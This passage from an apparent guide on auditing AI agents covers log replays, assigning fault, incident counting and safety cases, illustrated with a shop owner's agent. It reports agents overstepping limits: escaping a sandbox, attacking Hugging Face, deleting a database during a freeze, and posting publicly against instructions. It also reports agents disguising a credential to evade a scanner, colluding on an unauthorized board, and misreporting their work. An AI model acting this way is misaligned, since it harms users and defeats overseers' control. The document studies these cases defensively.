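A replay predicts what would have happened only until its verdict differs from the original one. If the monitor had refused the deletion, the agent would have done something else, and the log doesn't record what.

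OpenAI has used replays to test its monitoring. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later tested its new safeguards on the recorded activity. They would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is good evidence of when the alert would have come, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch a different attack, because OpenAI built them after studying this one. It also doesn't show what the security team would have done with the alert.

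OpenAI also tried a looser kind of replay, in which a model works through the same situation again. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI put the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The model didn't always attempt the same thing again, so part of any difference could be due to chance.

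One of those low-severity misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It timed out before it ran. The damage might have been small even if it had run, but an investigator should grade what the agent attempted separately from what happened.

### What a replay can't reveal

A log covers only the channels somebody thought to record. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. A replay that checked each agent's transcript against the rules for a single agent could easily miss that they were working together.

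The shop owner can look for gaps in her log by comparing it with a record that neither the agent nor the harness writes, such as the database's own list of changes. If the database recorded a deletion at 3:40 and her log has no matching entry, the agent or somebody else has a route around the monitor. She should run this comparison every night, because few other checks can expose a route she doesn't know about.

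A replay also repeats any labelling mistake. If the harness labelled the command that blanked out a customer's details as an ordinary update, the replay will not show a deletion. The log entry should therefore contain the raw command as well as the label, so that somebody can correct the labelling software and run the log again.

Harm is harder to find when every step leading to it was permitted. Suppose the owner lets the shop agent look up an order to investigate a fault. The agent copies the customer's address into a test file, which is allowed because it has permission to edit the repository. A week later, the owner approves a new version of the shop, which puts the file online. Every step complied with the rules, so the replay shows no violation.

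OpenAI's long-running model did something similar on purpose. While solving a problem, it found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to get them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential, and stated in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking each action on its own was no longer enough, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

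Such a monitor predicts where a series of steps will lead, so it can detect harm that no formula describes. Like any classifier, it will sometimes be wrong.

### Assigning fault

When something has gone wrong, five questions help to work out what to repair:

| Question | Where to look | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone state the limit? | The instructions and the mode in force | Whoever wrote them |
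| Did software enforce it on the route the agent used? | The rule applied, and independent records such as the database's | Whoever built the harness |
| Did the agent break the limit or misread it? | What the agent had read, and what it wrote before acting | The model's developer, and for a misreading also the author of the instructions |
| Did a person approve the action? | The text on the screen and the answer | The approver, or whoever designed the request |
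| Did a stop order work? | The time of the order and of the agent's last action | Whoever runs the agent |

Several people can be at fault for the same incident. Asking, for each fault, whether fixing it alone would have prevented the outcome helps show where to start.

#### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and posting about it on X. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. But the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

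Lemkin had stated the limit clearly, but nothing enforced it, and he complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. He hadn't approved the deletion, and the freeze was itself a stop order, given only in words. On the third question, the evidence favours a broken limit over a misread one, because the agent wrote afterwards that it had ignored the freeze. But such messages are poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model generates them after the event, like any other text. This agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

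Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan without risking their code. Separating the databases would probably have prevented the loss on its own, even if the model had still acted against its instructions.

#### A public post against instructions

The long-running OpenAI model took part in an internal test based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better method. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then submitted its result on GitHub.

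Here two people had given conflicting instructions, and the model could have misread which one applied. That might explain why it tried to post on GitHub, but not why it spent an hour getting through a barrier. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up on that part of the task. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so a third possibility is that the model forgot the instruction, rather than misreading it or knowingly breaking it. Checking the log for a mention of the Slack instruction shortly before the post could help to distinguish these explanations.

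OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later records cite it. Nobody seems to have suffered, and the contest may even have benefited. Still, the model had no permission to make this disclosure, and OpenAI couldn't undo it.

#### The Hugging Face attack

About 700 of the 1,200 agents taking a test of their hacking skills joined in an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. Software limited the agents by isolating them, until they got out. No published account mentions a person approving the attack.

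The question about a stop order has the clearest answer, which is that nobody stopped the agents before the break-in. Records of what they had done existed, but nobody read them in time. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

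On the same day, 20 July, OpenAI published its post on the long-running model, stating that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access. That statement is compatible with the attack, because it covered employees' use of one model and the attack happened in a test. But the two together show that a reassurance about one setting is weak evidence about another.

#### An alert that came in time

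On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a gap in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet and query a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had adopted a rule in August for alerts about critical security boundaries. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. Monitoring detected the problem in the September run, but the run apparently continued for about two hours past that limit, unless staff had put the alert in a less serious category.

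OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of the order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The control is built into the system that runs the models, so research jobs don't each need their own off switch. Nearly all the remaining delay is the time people take to decide whether to stop a job.

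#### A case nobody outside can judge yet

An experimental OpenAI model also accessed a database of the Australian health system. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) covers the case in a single sentence, without enough detail to answer any of the five questions. The database could have been left open, or the model could have got past a barrier that it recognised as one, and each would need a different fix.

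### Fixing the model or watching it

After the GitHub post and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the long-running model. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added the monitor for whole sequences. It reports that doing better on tests made from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. That supports the method, though OpenAI gives no figures.

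In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praises the pause and the disclosure but rejects the approach as a lasting solution, arguing that if a model keeps trying to get around restrictions whenever that helps with the task, and its developer knows this, the attempts will become harder to catch as the model improves. OpenAI warns in its own post that long-running models can learn the blind spots of an approval system, which supports part of this objection.

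The disagreement depends on whether monitors improve as fast as the models they watch. A company that uses someone else's model can't do much about its tendencies, so monitoring and restricting access are the shop owner's main options either way. The objection is stronger for a developer, who can do more about those tendencies.

### Counting incidents

METR has also collected cases in which agents acted against their users' intent. A collection like this can show what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions the cases came from. A case can enter it only if somebody noticed the behaviour, kept the records and was willing to report it, so cases in which an agent overstepped without visible damage will be underrepresented.

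A fixed set of runs makes it possible to calculate a rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. They all occurred in 10 runs, or 8% of the total, with a Wilson interval of about 5% to 14%. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, but this overstates the share of runs affected because some runs had more than one unsanctioned action. The 8% rate applies only to runs like these, and the choice of tasks can raise or lower it considerably.

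AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, show how much depends on the setting. The tests, all run in simulation, covered supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of the model carried out an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The comparison is more informative than either rate, since ordinary users don't work in that scenario or without the safeguards.

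Incident counts also rise when people monitor agents more closely. OpenAI now monitors far more of its models' activity than it did in the spring, and Rai reports that the company's review of past actions may turn up more incidents. A higher count next year could mean that agents behave worse, that more of them are at work, or that fewer incidents go unnoticed. For readers to tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to publish the number of monitored sessions along with the number of incidents.

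### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It would go ahead without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

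The two faults are worse together, because a user who can't rely on the agent's report can't easily tell when the agent has gone too far. Anyone running such a model needs a log that comes from the harness.

Mint reports that the model had improved in another respect, "model laziness", which means putting in less effort when a task gets difficult. OpenAI faced a choice between a more persistent model and one that stays within its permissions. This fits the idea that pressure to finish makes agents overstep their permissions, but a single model that differs from its predecessor in several ways can't prove it.

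OpenAI tested its own model and judged the results itself, and the press accounts give no rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. The company gave up a planned release, which makes it more believable that the problem was real. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. The Wall Street Journal report quoted there says that the model that reached the internet on 20 September was a different one, and that OpenAI hoped to train GPT-6.1 Astra's base model further for later GPT-6 models.

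On 18 November, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

### Safety cases

An outside judge needs a safety case as well as a log and a list of incidents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which failures can kill people have long used safety cases. Each has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. For example, the evidence "we ran 3,000 tests without a failure" supports the claim "fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions will fail" only with the further argument that the tests resemble real use. A safety case must include that argument in writing so that others can challenge it.

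Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain in this way why they think their systems are safe enough. Their proposal doesn't cover companies that build products on those models. The shop owner, who is even further removed from the developers, would have to write her own case using whatever they choose to publish.

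A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe and had missed the dangers they were supposed to find.

#### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 would require a safety case before a company starts a large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically,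 so silence would count as a refusal, as it does in the shop's harness.

Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which such recognition blocks further progress. OpenAI, quoted in The Indian Express, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

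At first the guidelines covered only this stage of training, not how employees or customers used a finished model. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. On 30 November it proposed that developers across the industry should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

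The veto is a good idea because a single doubtful manager can stop a run without persuading the others. But all the reviewers in the September proposal work for the company whose release depends on their decision. The November process adds possible oversight by a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation, which is more distant but still not an outside reviewer.

#### Autonomy certificates

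Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" for agents. Each certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the working agent and an "autonomy case" arguing that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or send the case back. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

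Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by having it attempt a set of tasks with no help from a user, then with approvals only, then with increasing user involvement until it passes. The level depends on the least help the agent needs to pass.

This measures how much help an agent needs, not whether it stays within its permission. Emily's agent needed no help to delete emails, but she had asked only for suggestions. A certificate would show her that the agent could work alone, but she would also need a test of out-of-authorisation actions to decide whether to let it.

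### When an update voids the evidence

A certificate in this scheme lapses when the agent's technical make-up or its environment changes. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains a tool for manipulating a database, and so may face untested situations that require approval. The developer would then repeat the certification procedure, with a faster review for minor updates.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a warning about the word "minor". A customer who had tested GPT-6 Astra and carried the results over to its successor would have been wrong about exactly the behaviour that matters here. For the shop, different changes void different evidence:

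| Change | What the owner has to check again |
|---|---|
| New model version | How often the agent oversteps and asks, and whether it can get around the harness |
| New tool or password | Whether every route to the database passes the monitor, and whether the labels are right |
| New version of a rule | Old logs, replayed against the new version |
| New design for approval requests | How many bad requests she catches |

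A new model can also weaken the evidence about an unchanged harness. The proof that the agent can't delete an account without approval assumes nothing about the model, so it formally survives an update. But the owner believes the proof's assumptions partly because no agent has yet found a way around the monitor. OpenAI's sandbox had held against models that gave up, until a more persistent one spent an hour looking for a weakness. Each new model therefore calls for a new attempt to break the harness, preferably with that model as the attacker. OpenAI now makes such attempts continuously, using teams of its strongest models.

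### A one-page case for the shop agent

The owner's case could look like this:

**Claim:** No customer account disappears overnight unless the owner has decided that it should.

**Scope:** This shop, with the current model, harness, instructions and tools, in any mode up to UNATTENDED.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every command that could delete an account passes the monitor | A list of all working passwords; nightly comparison with the database's own record |
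| The monitor recognises every deletion | One tool for deletions; the harness refuses commands it doesn't know; example traces with raw commands |
| Only the owner can approve | She approves on a phone that the agent can't reach |
| The monitor follows its rule | A step-by-step proof; replays of past logs; a test that it recovers correctly from a crash |
| The owner understands what she approves (weakest premise) | Requests state the consequences; her answers to invented requests |

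**Expires:** At any change to the model, harness, instructions or tools.

**Argument:** The first four premises establish that she approved every deletion. The last one turns her approval into a decision.

The last premise is the weakest. Even with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' test, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests, and someone answering at three in the morning might approve more. The incidents at OpenAI are a reason to raise the owner's guess of 1% for an unknown route to the database, but hardly to a quarter.

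She could avoid the problem by claiming only that she approved every deletion. That claim would be easier to defend, but less reassuring to a customer whose account was deleted.

It would be better to make a mistaken approval less harmful. If the shop keeps deleted accounts for 30 days, she can restore one when the customer complains. She should practise restoring an account herself beforehand, because Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether a restore was possible. Deleting a duplicate is never urgent, so the harness could hold these requests until 9 a.m., when she is awake. She would have to exempt them from the 30-minute deadline, or the first duplicate of the night would send the agent to HALT.
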